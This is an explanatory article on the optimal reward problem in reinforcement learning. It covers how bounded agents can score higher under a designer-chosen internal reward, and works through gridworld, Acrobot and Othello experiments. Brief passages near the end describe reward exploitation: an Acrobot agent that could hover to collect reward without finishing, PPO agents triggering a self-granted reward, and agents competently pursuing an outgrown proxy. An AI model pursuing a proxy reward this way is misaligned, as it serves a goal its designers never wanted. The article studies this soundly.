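# The Optimal Reward Problem: Why Limited Agents Can Do Better with Goals Other Than Their Designer's

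## What is the optimal reward problem?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The program's designer has a goal for it and can score its behaviour against that goal. The optimal reward problem is to choose the reward that leads the program to score highest. A program with little time, memory or foresight can often score higher with a reward other than the score itself, even though the score seems the natural choice and most designers use it.

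*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the problem in terms of evolution, with reproductive success as the score. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) wrote the definition as an equation. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), restated the problem for an engineer building a single agent.

### A small world and its vocabulary

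One experiment in the 2009 paper illustrates all the basic terms. An animal lives on a 6-by-6 board divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water. At each time step the animal can eat, drink, or try to move one square north, south, east or west, though moves sometimes fail. Eating keeps hunger away for one time step. After the animal drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so after about ten steps on average. A thirsty animal cannot eat. The experimenters award one point for every time step on which the animal is not hungry, and nothing for drinking.

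The *agent* is the learning program that picks the actions. The *environment* is everything the agent has to deal with, including the animal's own hunger and thirst as well as the board. The *state* is the agent's information about its situation at a given moment. Here it consists of the square the agent occupies, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which makes 36 × 2 × 2 = 144 states. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, which the agent receives when it reaches that state.

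The agent tries to maximise the total of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The agents in the 2009 experiments used γ = 0.99, so a meal worth 1 counts for about 0.90 if it is ten steps away and about 0.37 if it is a hundred steps away. The *value function* is the agent's learned prediction of this discounted total from each state:

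V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, starting from state s

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Reward and value come apart easily. Say the reward pays 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. An animal that stands hungry one square from the food, with its thirst quenched, receives nothing there. Yet the state has a high value, because a meal is two steps away. The water corner pays nothing either, and it too acquires value, since drinking opens the way to eating.

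The 2009 agents learned these predictions by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent changes the entry like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

The maximum runs over the actions b available in s′, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally acts at random to keep exploring. Suppose all entries start at zero and α is 0.1. The first meal raises the entry for eating at the food corner to 0.1. The next time the agent steps onto that corner ready to eat, the entry for that step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Value spreads backwards from the food one step at a time, so it reaches the steps near the water, at the far end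 of the trail, last.

### One reward with two jobs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function both scores the agent and guides its learning. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call these roles evaluation and guidance. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) describe this practice as a confound and say that researchers seldom ask whether the agent's goals should be the same as the designer's.

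The optimal reward problem involves two separate reward functions. The *designer's reward* (also called objective, extrinsic or fitness-based reward) is the measure by which the designer scores the agent. The *agent's reward* (also called internal or intrinsic reward) is the function the agent learns or plans from. Designers are free to choose the agent's reward, though standard diagrams obscure this by showing reward arriving from the environment, as if an outside critic supplied it. Sorg points out that such critics rarely exist; designers build the critic along with everything else.

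Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. A reward given only at the end of a game is sparse, so the program may learn from it slowly. Adding a reward for capturing the opposing queen gives more frequent feedback, although the designer has no interest in queens as such. However, the program may then chase queens and lose games. Under the optimal reward problem, the designer judges each reward function by how many games the program wins, and drops the queen reward if it leads to fewer wins.

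The optimal reward problem assumes that the designer has stated the goal correctly. Designers often can't do this. Sorg mentions a self-driving car that uses the shoulder of the road because nobody thought to penalise it, but sets that separate difficulty aside. Even when the designer's measure is right, an agent may do better by that measure by pursuing a different one.

### The formal statement

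In symbols, the problem is to find

R∗ = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ F(h) ], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(R), M⟩

On the board with food and water, the symbols mean the following.

- M is one environment, that is, a board with the food and the water in particular corners. P is the distribution of environments, which gives each board its probability. Food and water can occupy two different corners in 12 ways.
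- A is the agent with everything settled except its reward: the learning rule, the table, the discount factor. A(R) is the same agent with reward function R installed.
- h is a history, the full record of observations and actions over one lifetime, which in this experiment lasts 75,000 time steps. ⟨A(R), M⟩ is the probability distribution over histories that results when A(R) lives in M. The sign ~ means "drawn from".
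- F(h) is the designer's score for that history, here the number of time steps without hunger.
- 𝓡 is the set of reward functions from which the designer may choose. The experimenters allowed rewards that depend only on hunger and thirst, four combinations in all, with values between −1 and 1. On a coarse grid of values this gave them 3,240 candidates.
- E is the average over both draws, of the board and of the history. "Arg max" picks out the reward function at which that average is highest.

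R appears in the formula only inside A(R), so the agent's reward matters to the designer only through the behaviour it produces. Accumulating its own reward does not in itself raise the agent's score. The score also doesn't apply the agent's discount factor. A meal at step 70,000 adds as much to F as a meal at step 7, even though an agent with γ = 0.99 gives almost no weight to anything a thousand steps away.

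A designer's goals need to meet only fairly weak conditions to be expressed as scores for whole histories. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identified these conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. If the designer can rank any two histories, or gambles over histories, and the ranking obeys the four classical axioms of expected utility theory, then some function F expresses it. Turning F into a reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition. Adding the same step before two possible futures must scale the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Without this condition, the matching reward may depend on the entire past, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

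This matters because the theory's one general guarantee needs the designer's reward to be among the candidates. Write J(R) for the expected score E[F(h)] that the agent achieves with reward R, and R_D for the designer's reward. By definition R∗ has the highest J in the set 𝓡. So if R_D is in 𝓡, then

J(R∗) ≥ J(R_D)

and that is the whole proof. The maximum of a set is at least as large as any member of it. Nothing about the agent or the environment enters the argument, and at worst the answer to the problem is R_D itself. Usually the designer's score has many translations into reward. Singh and colleagues count any function that pays some amount for a point-scoring state and some smaller amount for every other state, and R∗ does at least as well as the best of these that 𝓡 contains.

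The guarantee is easy to establish and correspondingly weak. It holds only on average, so the agent with R∗ may do worse than the agent with R_D on a particular board. It doesn't account for the work of finding R∗. It also doesn't mean that the gain is ever more than zero. That depends on the agent's limits, because an agent that already behaves perfectly when it learns from the designer's reward has nothing to gain from another.

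### A search inside a search

To evaluate one reward function, the experimenters sampled a board, started an agent with a fresh table, let it learn from that reward for one lifetime, and counted its points. They repeated this on more boards and averaged the results. They did this for all 3,240 reward functions, trying several learning rates and exploration rates for each and keeping the best result. Even one lifetime per reward function would take 243 million time steps.

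The optimal reward problem involves two nested searches. The outer one, the *reward search*, is for a good reward function. The inner one is the agent's own learning, in which it looks for good behaviour given whatever reward function it has. Bratman and colleagues explain that the reward search has to be the outer one because a policy is good or bad only relative to some reward, so the agent needs a reward before it can look for a policy.

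Little information passes between the two levels. The agent never sees the points and learns from R alone, while the reward search uses only the score from each lifetime. When a lifetime ends, the agent's table disappears, along with whatever the agent had learned about getting from the water to the food on its board, and the next agent starts again with only the reward function.

Sorg replaces the distribution P with a single environment, without losing generality. For example, the 12 boards can be combined into one environment where chance picks a board before the first time step and that board stays in place for the whole lifetime. An agent in this environment produces each history with the same probability as when the experimenters drew the board, so every reward function keeps its expected score and R∗ stays the same. The agent does not observe the draw, so it still has to discover where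 the food is.

### Means, ends and the devaluation test

A *means*, or instrumental goal, is something an agent pursues for what it leads to. An *end*, or terminal goal, is something the agent's reward function rewards directly. By the designer's measure, water is only a means, because drinking scores no points.

Whether something is a means or an end for the agent depends on its reward. An agent that learns from the points alone can come to seek water because its value function predicts meals after drinks. Water is then a means for the agent, as it is for the designer. If an otherwise identical agent has a reward that also subtracts a little for every time step the agent is thirsty, being free of thirst is an end for that agent, though it is still a means for the designer.

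Once these agents have learned their way around, both shuttle between the water and the food, so ordinary observation will not tell them apart. A *devaluation test* can. The experimenter cuts the link between the means and its end, lets the agents go on learning, and sees whether they still pursue the means. In this world, the experimenter could take the food away. The agent that learned from points then stops earning them in the food corner, so its value function's entries for that corner fall. The entries for the water fall too, because they were only ever predictions of food. In time the agent has no more reason to visit the water than any other square. The agent with the thirst penalty goes on drinking, because learning changes its value function but not its reward function, which still penalizes thirst at every step.

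The contrast has a background in animal psychology. Singh and colleagues cite the finding that a signal paired with food becomes rewarding but stops being so unless the pairing is repeated, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without any such pairing. Psychologists took this as evidence that exploration is rewarding in its own right.

The test may need to run for a long time, though, because learned value can fade slowly. Suppose the Q-learning agent tries to eat at the empty food corner and nothing happens. It is still in the same state, so the update rule uses the same entry it is correcting. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each failed attempt multiplies that entry by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999, so the entry takes about 700 failures to halve. An experimenter who checked after fifty failures would see both agents still walking to the water and might conclude that both valued it for its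 own sake. If learning had been switched off before the food disappeared, the table would never change, and the test could not distinguish the two agents however long it ran.

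## Why can a limited agent do better with a goal other than its designer's?

The best reward is guaranteed to do at least as well as the designer's, but not to do better. To do better, it has to lead the agent, with its particular weaknesses, to behave in a way that scores higher on the designer's reward. The agent can do this without maximising the new reward well, which matters because, as Sorg concedes, an agent that is bad at maximising its designer's reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too.

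### Six agents

Sorg and colleagues made the question precise by comparing six agents. They write θ for everything about an agent except its reward, including its learning rate, planning depth and algorithm. A designer can leave θ at its usual values, search for the best θ in the set Θ that the available computer can run, or, in principle, search the set Θ̄ of all possible agents with no limit on computation. For each of these three options, the designer can either give the agent the designer's own reward or search for the best reward in the set 𝓡, which makes six agents. Sorg and colleagues score all six by the designer's measure.

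| | Customary θ | Best θ in Θ | Best θ in Θ̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer's reward** | A: conventional agent | B: best affordable agent with this reward | C: best possible agent with this reward |
| **Best reward in 𝓡** | D: conventional agent with a chosen reward | E: boundedly optimal agent | F: unbounded agent |

Agent E's name comes from Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), which set out to design programs provably better than any other in their class on a given machine. Their definition does not include a separate reward. It covers every program the machine can run, so the best of them does at least as well as E.

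Most of the ranking follows from one fact: enlarging a set never lowers its maximum. The customary θ belongs to Θ, and Θ lies inside Θ̄, so scores can only rise or stay level from left to right. The designer's reward belongs to 𝓡, so they can only rise or stay level from top to bottom. Hence

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F,  A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F,  and B ≤ E

The argument does not rank B against D, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether to spend time tuning the agent or its reward. It also does not rank C against E.

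One of the two conjectures Sorg and colleagues added is that E does strictly better than B for many environments and many sets Θ. A chosen reward would then close part of the gap between the best agent possible within the agent's limits and the best agent possible without them. Definitions alone can't guarantee this, so it has to be tested with experiments.

The other conjecture is that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a chosen reward. The 2010 paper states it as a claim about E and F, but its reasoning concerns C and F. A year later Sorg treated it as a consequence of the definitions. Θ̄ contains every rule that leads from histories to actions. One of those rules scores highest by the designer's measure, and C can follow it with the designer's reward installed. A different reward can't produce a rule outside Θ̄, so C = F. Since E ≤ F, it follows that E ≤ C, which the ordering alone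 did not establish.

The proof is easy because "unbounded" here means unbounded in every respect. An agent with unlimited planning but a poor memory is still bounded, and it can gain a great deal from a goal other than its designer's.

### A planner that cannot see far enough

Finding the best θ is usually intractable, so Sorg and colleagues mostly compared A with D. In one experiment, they varied the agent's limits step by step. The agent is a bird in a world of nine squares arranged in three rows. Walls separate the rows except at the left-hand edge, so each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. The bird can move in four directions or eat. After eating, it is satiated for one time step, and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each satiated step and 0 otherwise. The bird sees its own square,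 its hunger and the position of the worm.

The bird plans. It counts what has followed each action in each state, uses the frequencies as a model T of the world, and looks d steps ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q_{d−1}(s′, b), with Q₀ = 0

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is again 0.99. The bird takes the action with the highest Q_d, breaking ties at random.

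Ties turn out to be the whole difficulty. Suppose the bird has an accurate model and stands, hungry, at the end of the top corridor, while the worm is at the end of the bottom one. The shortest route takes two moves left, two down and two right, and then the bird must eat. That makes seven actions. The reward belongs to the satiated state that follows, so the planner counts it only at the eighth step. Now work upwards from the shallowest planner:

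- At depth 1, Q₁ is just the present reward. The bird is hungry, so all five actions score 0.
- At depth 2, each action scores 0 plus 0.99 times the best Q₁ in the next state. The bird will be hungry there as well, so all five score 0 again.
- The same holds up to depth 7, because no sequence of seven steps from this square contains any reward.
- At depth 8, moving left scores 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, and the other four actions score 0.

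From this square, a planner of depth 7 therefore chooses its next action at random, while a planner of depth 8 goes straight to the worm. Shallower planners miss the worm from more of the squares. At depth 3, the bird notices it only from the neighbouring square or the worm's own square. At depth 1, it never does, because the reward for a satiated step is the same whatever the bird does next.

Random wandering will eventually bring the bird within range, but slowly. At the closed end of a corridor only one action in five gets it anywhere. The experimenters therefore searched over rewards of the form

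R(s, a) = β_E × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of time steps since the bird last took action a in state s. With β_E = 1 and β_c = 0, this is the designer's reward. A positive β_c pays for actions the bird has not taken recently. If the bird bumped into a wall on the previous step, then c = 1 for that action and bumping again earns no bonus. Moving left, if it last did so fifty steps ago, earns 0.98β_c. The tie is gone. The bird still cannot see a route to the worm, but it stops repeating itself, and a tour of the corridors brings it within range far sooner.

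Sorg and colleagues searched for the best coefficients separately at each depth from 0 to 9, using runs of 10,000 steps. They then tested those coefficients and the designer's reward over 200,000 steps, averaged across 200 trials. At depth 0 the two agents did equally well, because an agent that does not plan behaves randomly whatever its reward. They also did equally well at depths 8 and 9, where the designer's reward already produced the best possible behaviour. At the depths in between, the chosen reward helped greatly. At some of them, a planner with the chosen reward matched or beat one that used the designer's reward and looked two steps further ahead. This can save a lot of computing, because two more levels make a search tree with five actions at each step twenty-five times as large.

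Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern elsewhere, with the benefit peaking at some intermediate level of limitation and shrinking towards zero at both extremes. The claim about the extremes is secure, because an agent that ignores its reward can't be helped by a better one, and an unbounded agent has no room to improve. The location of the peak is less certain because it depends on which rewards the designer may choose from.

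A later experiment in Sorg's thesis shows this. In that version of the corridors, moves fail one time in ten, and the reward arrives on eating, so a depth of seven suffices. Sorg allowed a separate reward for every pair of observation and action, 324 numbers in all. With that much freedom, some reward yields the best score at any depth from 1 upwards, and in the runs Sorg plotted, even the planner of depth 1 came close to that score. Deeper planners did better with the designer's reward, so the gain from replacing it was largest at depth 1 and fell steadily as depth increased. The planner of depth 1 did poorly when Sorg allowed only a few coefficients on recency. The gain seems to peak at middle depths only when the rewards merely nudge the agent, because it then needs some foresight to use them.

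A table of 324 rewards also may not count as a "goal". A designer can take any rule of behaviour and give the agent a reward of 0 when it follows the rule and −1 when it departs from it. Sorg shows that any planner that looks at least one step ahead will then follow the rule, however bad its model of the world. In that case, the designer has done all the planning and written the answer into the reward. The recency reward is more interesting because it has only two coefficients and does not encode a route to the worm.

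### When the food is hidden

The next experiment kept the corridors, but the bird now notices the worm only when they share a square. Its planning has no depth limit, but it has no memory and treats its current observation (its square, its hunger, and whether a worm is present) as a complete description of the world. The results below are for 200,000 steps, averaged across 200 trials.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
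|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 0.0060 | about 167 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | about 13 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | about 8.7 |

The unbounded agent remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal, and its score is easy to verify by hand. After a meal, the next worm is equally likely to be in either of the other two corridors. If the bird has just eaten at the end of the top or bottom corridor, it should check the middle one first, which is five moves away. Half the time the worm isn't there, and the bird must go five moves further to the last corridor, so it makes 7.5 moves on average. If it starts from the middle corridor, the first check takes five moves and the second, if needed, takes six more, for an average of 8. The three starting points are equally common and eating takes one more step, so the bird needs 8⅔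 steps per worm on average. This gives 0.1154 worms per step, almost exactly the measured rate.

With the designer's reward, the bird does surprisingly badly, about 700 times worse than chance, because of its model. At first nothing in the model leads to reward, so the bird rates every action equally and wanders until it happens to eat. If it eats in the top corridor, the model records that stepping onto the last square there leads to a worm. It has no such record for anywhere else, so the bird goes back. Each time it finds nothing, the estimated chance of a worm there drops, first to a half, then to a third, and so on. The estimate never reaches zero, so the bird keeps returning there rather than trying places where its model predicts no food. Meanwhile the real worm is in another corridor, and under the rules no worm can appear in the top corridor again until the bird eats somewhere else.

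Singh and colleagues ran the same experiment with lifetimes of 10,000 steps. They describe the model as "hallucinating" food where the agent has found it before. Their agents ate 60.5 worms per lifetime when behaving randomly, 1.1 with the designer's reward and 408.7 with the best reward. The 1.1 fits the explanation that a bird with the designer's reward eats about once and then gets stuck, while a random bird does better because it has no beliefs to act on.

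The best reward had coefficients of 0.147 for being satiated and 0.989 for recency. The recency coefficient had to be almost seven times as large because the bonus must outweigh the rewards the model wrongly predicts, as well as break ties. The recency bonus is about 0.49 for a step the bird last took two time steps ago and about 0.94 for one it last took twenty time steps ago. That difference of 0.45 is three times the reward for a meal. Without the coefficient for being satiated, the bird would have no reason to eat a worm it was standing on, except as one more novelty. With this reward, the bird reached about 65 per cent of the unbounded agent's score, even though its model was as wrong as before.

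Both successful agents tour the corridors. The unbounded agent does so to find the worm, because it knows from memory that an unchecked corridor may hold it. The forgetful bird can't work this out, however long it plans, because its model lacks the relevant facts, so it has to be rewarded for the tour itself. The basic reason a limited agent can do better with another goal is that the reward can make a step worth taking even when the agent can't work out how that step serves the designer's goal.

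### A learner with a coarse view

The corridor world was built to expose particular weaknesses, so it is weak evidence about how often such gains occur. Sorg and colleagues therefore also used Acrobot, a standard test problem that other researchers devised. Acrobot is an arm with two links that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply torque only at the joint between the links, and it has to swing the tip above a line one arm's length above the fixed joint. The designer wants it to do this 50 times in as few time steps as possible.

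The agent used Q-learning, but it could not keep a table with a row for each state because the arm's angles and speeds vary continuously. Instead, it divided each of the four dimensions into k bins and applied what it learned in one state to the others in the same bin. It used 48 overlapping sets of bins. A smaller k lets the agent apply each lesson to more states, so it has less to learn separately, but makes it harder to distinguish states that need different actions. The best k is not obvious, and the experimenters tried a range of values.

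The designer's reward of −1 for every time step is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a position near the line from one near the bottom. The experimenters searched over rewards that combined a constant with the height h of the tip, which runs from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5. The best reward they found was about −0.1 + h at every resolution k. It beat the designer's reward except at k = 2, where the learner's view was too coarse for height to be useful. From many starting values of k, the designer could gain more by improving the reward than by improving k.

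Oddly, the winning reward is positive for every time step on which the agent fails to finish while the tip is between heights 0.1 and 0.5. An agent skilled enough to keep the tip in that band could collect more reward by hovering there than by crossing the line. The learner in the experiment evidently didn't do this, since it finished sooner than the agent it was compared with, but the reward worked for the designer only because that learner was limited.

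Newer learning algorithms show similar gains and losses. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm for neural networks. The agents did better with a reward chosen by search than with the plain task reward, even on a task not used in the search. But in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), PPO agents did worse with an extra reward they could trigger themselves than without it, even though solving the task was the best policy under that reward. So a designer can't judge a reward for a limited agent by asking what a perfect agent would do with it.

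### When the designer tunes everything else as well

Most of these comparisons set a conventional agent beside the same agent with a better reward (A against D). They are open to the objection that the computing time used to find the reward might have done more good if it had been used for deeper planning. Sorg's thesis left this question open.

In another of their searches, Singh and colleagues again tuned the learning and exploration rates for each candidate, and the best reward still outperformed the designer's. That comparison is close to B against E, but it doesn't count the resources used to search for the reward.

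Bratman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mitigation, only one of which counts the computation needed to find a better reward. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward improves on the designer's, however long it takes to find. For *strong mitigation*, an agent that uses part of its computing budget to learn a reward must beat a conventional agent that uses the whole of the same budget to act well by the designer's reward. Each agent may use whichever planning settings suit it best within the budget, which the experimenters measured as processor time per decision.

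The first experiment used a larger set of corridors, 5 squares by 3, and planners of depth 3 to 11. Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the agent that learned its reward did better. Above that, the conventional agent did better, and at depth 11 it behaved optimally. The gain from learning a reward therefore remained after tuning, but only when time per decision was short.

In a bigger corridor world, the agents planned with UCT, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The experimenters tuned the number and length of the samples. With a correct model of the world, the agent that learned its reward did better than the agent using the designer's reward when they had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. With a model that was wrong in places, the threshold was about 2 milliseconds. When the agents had to learn the model themselves, the agent that learned its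 reward did better at every setting tried, partly because its reward made it explore, which improved the model.

Results were more mixed on a task in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. With a correct model, reward learning did better at time limits below about 4 milliseconds, but only when the agent could switch rewards as the situation changed, in effect setting itself one subgoal after another. An agent limited to a single reward did poorly. When the planner also had to learn its model, the reward-switching agent did badly too, possibly because the planner kept changing while the agent was learning which rewards suited it.

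The most demanding test was the board game Othello, against a fixed opponent that also used UCT. Learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision when the agent took 500 samples, each 25 moves deep. Even so, the agents that learned rewards did better than conventional agents given equal time, because they could choose good moves from fewer and shorter samples.

These results answer the objection only for the settings that Bratman and colleagues tuned, which were planning depth and the number of samples. A designer could also change the algorithm or add the memory that the forgetful bird lacked. The comparison in the small corridor world was also somewhat uneven, because the rewards could use the bird's distance from the worm, while the conventional planner had no separate way to use it. Some of the advantage may have come from that information rather than from learning a reward. However,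 reward learning also won in the larger corridor worlds, where the distance was absent.

### What changes as agents grow more capable?

Sorg and colleagues conclude that as the range of agents a designer can build widens towards Θ̄, a chosen reward contributes less and less. This is certainly true at the limit, but the decline need not be steady, because making a very weak agent somewhat stronger can increase what it gains from a well-chosen reward. In the corridor experiment, the benefit rose with planning depth before it fell, and in Acrobot, the coarsest learner was the only one that a reward for height could not help.

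How limited an agent is also depends on its world. On a board of nine squares, a bird that can see the worm does as well looking eight steps ahead as looking infinitely far ahead. If the worm is hidden, no amount of foresight is enough. Sorg expects real agents to remain limited because the real world is too large to model or learn exactly. If designers give their more capable agents harder problems, choosing a reward that differs from the designer's goal may remain useful for a long time.

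The claim that the benefit fades assumes that the designer chooses the best reward afresh whenever the agent changes. A reward chosen for a weak agent and left in place may make a stronger agent do worse. In the visible corridor world, once the bird can see eight steps ahead, the designer's reward already produces the best behaviour. Adding a reward for novelty cannot raise the score, and a large one may lower it. The Acrobot reward is riskier still for an agent that learns to hover. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion about evolution from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels: an agent that fully understands how the world works does strictly better if it values only its number of descendants than if it also values intermediate actions such as eating.

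An outgrown reward of this kind resembles the more familiar problem of an agent optimising an imperfect proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer who has to use such a proxy because their preferences are too complex to specify exactly. In the optimal reward problem, the designer deliberately chooses a reward that differs from what they actually want, to suit a particular agent. Once the agent has changed, that difference may no longer help, leaving the designer with an agent that competently pursues something the designer never wanted for its own sake. Sorg similarly advises that the less limited an agent is, the better it does with a reward that depends on reaching the goal and leaves the route to the agent.

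## What do the best rewards found by search actually pay for?

The recency bonus that helped the forgetful bird rewards it for doing anything it has not done lately. In three other experiments, the search set a separate reward for each of several specific conditions, such as being thirsty, having a box half-open or having just eaten a fish. The best values it found show more directly what a limited agent benefits from being rewarded for.

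### A small penalty for thirst

On the board with food in one corner and water in another, a task now known as Hungry-Thirsty, each of the 3,240 candidate rewards consisted of four numbers. The best set that Singh and colleagues found in 2009 was:

- hungry and thirsty: −0.05
- hungry and not thirsty: −0.01
- not hungry and thirsty: 1.0
- not hungry and not thirsty: 0.5

The last two values apply only to the step after a meal. The reward is twice as large if the agent is thirsty at that step, but the agent can do little to collect the extra because thirst returns by chance, after roughly one meal in ten. The agent is hungry for most of its life, and while hungry it loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty.

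Singh and colleagues grouped the candidate rewards by the size of this thirst penalty and took the highest score in each group to see how much the penalty mattered. Every reward that beat the best version of the designer's reward penalised thirst. The scores peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 did better than no penalty.

The penalty gives the agent a reason to value water from its first drink, whereas under the designer's reward the water corner gains value only after the agent has eaten. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps, which at 0.04 a step is worth about 0.37 after discounting. That is less than the reward for one meal, and a trip to the food can bring several meals, so an agent that knows the board still leaves the water to eat. With a much larger penalty, it would do better to stay in the water corner and keep drinking. Some of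 the candidate rewards had roughly this effect, and their agents were free of thirst far more of the time than the winner's agents but ate less.

People find this balance hard to strike by hand. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes Hungry-Thirsty as a task for which practitioners have struggled to specify good rewards, and uses it in a study with 11 participants. Participants were 41 per cent more successful at picking rewards that led to good policies when they could see a measure of how well each reward agreed with a person's preferences between behaviours.

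The 2009 grid of values was coarse, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small programs that computed a reward from hunger and thirst, and the best of them outscored the 2009 winner. Letting the reward also depend on the agent's position raised the score only slightly. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, also used this task and found that evolved rewards helped slightly when the world stayed the same and more when the world changed or the agent's life was short.

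### The same goal with different numbers

Part of a winning reward's advantage may not come from expressing a different goal. Singh and colleagues therefore compared the winner with two versions of the designer's reward. The simple version gives a positive reward when the agent has just eaten and exactly 0 otherwise. In the other version, the search can choose both values, so the agent can receive a negative reward when hungry. Both versions express the same goal. If the agent lives forever and the discount factor is 0.99, subtracting 0.01 from the reward at every step lowers the value of every policy by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so their ranking stays the same.

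The simple version nevertheless did very poorly. Singh and colleagues put this down to exploration, and an example shows how it could happen. The agent's table starts with random entries between −0.001 and 0.001. Suppose the highest entry for some square, 0.0009, is for walking into a wall, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the reward for hunger is 0, each bump multiplies the entry by 0.999, so the agent may need hundreds of bumps before another action looks better. If the reward is −0.01, each bump also subtracts 0.001, half the width of the starting range, so the agent tries something else after a bump or two. Every action that leads to no food soon looks worse than the actions the agent hasn't tried, so it keeps moving around the board.

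The winning reward's gain over the simple version of the designer's reward therefore combines the effects of better exploration and a different goal. Only its gain over the best version is evidence that a different goal helps. This second gain can't be larger than the first, because the search for the best version also included the simple one. In Hungry-Thirsty it was still statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

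Even this comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the goal. Under the winning reward, an agent that is hungry and thirsty forever has a value of −5, while one that is only hungry has a value of −1. The thirst penalty may therefore also make the agent explore more when it most needs water.

### Two boxes

In the Boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the four-room, 6-by-6 board but put two boxes in randomly chosen corners, which gives six arrangements. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one time step and then fully open, when the food escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately after opening it. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. A meal scores one point and satiates the agent for one time step.

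The agent was again a Q-learner, and it could sense the state of both boxes from anywhere on the board. The experimenters tried 54,000 rewards, which assigned values to seven possible combinations of hunger and box states and ignored the agent's location. They ran the search under two conditions. In one, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The best rewards were as follows.

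| State | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In each condition, the best version of the designer's reward had only two values, one for satiated states and one for hungry states. These were 0.7 and −0.005 when there was food throughout, and 0.5 and −0.01 when food came late.

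When food is available throughout, the best reward function found by search gives a hungry agent 0.2 or 0.1 when a box is half-open. When food comes late, the best one gives a hungry agent −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 in every other state. For an agent that has finished learning, this is a bonus of 0.04 for opening a box, because adding 0.05 to every reward in this condition would not change which behaviour is best. The bonus is larger when food is available throughout, between 0.11 and 0.25 depending on which hungry states one compares. In both conditions, eating brings a higher reward than opening a box.

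The first two rows also depart from the designer's score, which gives one point for a meal whether or not the other box is open. Both winning rewards give more when it is open. This probably favours quick trips between the boxes, since an agent that has just come from the other box is more likely to eat while that box is still open. With the best version of the designer's reward, the agent mostly stayed near one box, waited for it to close and opened it again, while with the winning reward it ran back and forth and ate from both. Running is usually better than waiting because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the best route between the boxes takes fewer than ten on average.

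The winning reward beat the best version of the designer's reward in both conditions and beat the simple version by a large margin. However, Singh and colleagues had chosen the closing probability so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. The experiment is good evidence that a reward for opening boxes can beat the designer's, but it gives little evidence of how common such worlds are.

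### Boxes with nothing in them

The condition in which food comes late is much like a devaluation test, except that the link between opening boxes and eating is missing from the start. For 10,000 steps, opening a box leads to nothing that the designer scores, and the agent has had no meals that its value function could associate with boxes. If it keeps opening them, the reason must lie in its reward.

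The agent with the winning reward did keep opening the boxes. Singh and colleagues counted the time steps on which both boxes were open, and this agent had far more of them than one with the best version of the designer's reward. The second agent received the same −0.01 in every state during the first half of its life, so whatever it did with the boxes was only a by-product of exploring.

The 2009 paper reports that agents with the winning reward scored at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000, when the food arrived. They already knew where the boxes were, how to get from one to the other and how to open them. Agents with the designer's reward scored slowly at first and then faster, because they still had to learn that boxes lead to food.

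The agent thus treated opening boxes as an end in itself, though the designer wanted it only as a means. The reward search, by contrast, used information about the food, because it scored each reward over the agent's whole lifetime, including the second half. If the boxes had stayed empty for all 20,000 steps, every candidate would have scored zero, and the search would have had no basis for choosing one that rewards opening boxes.

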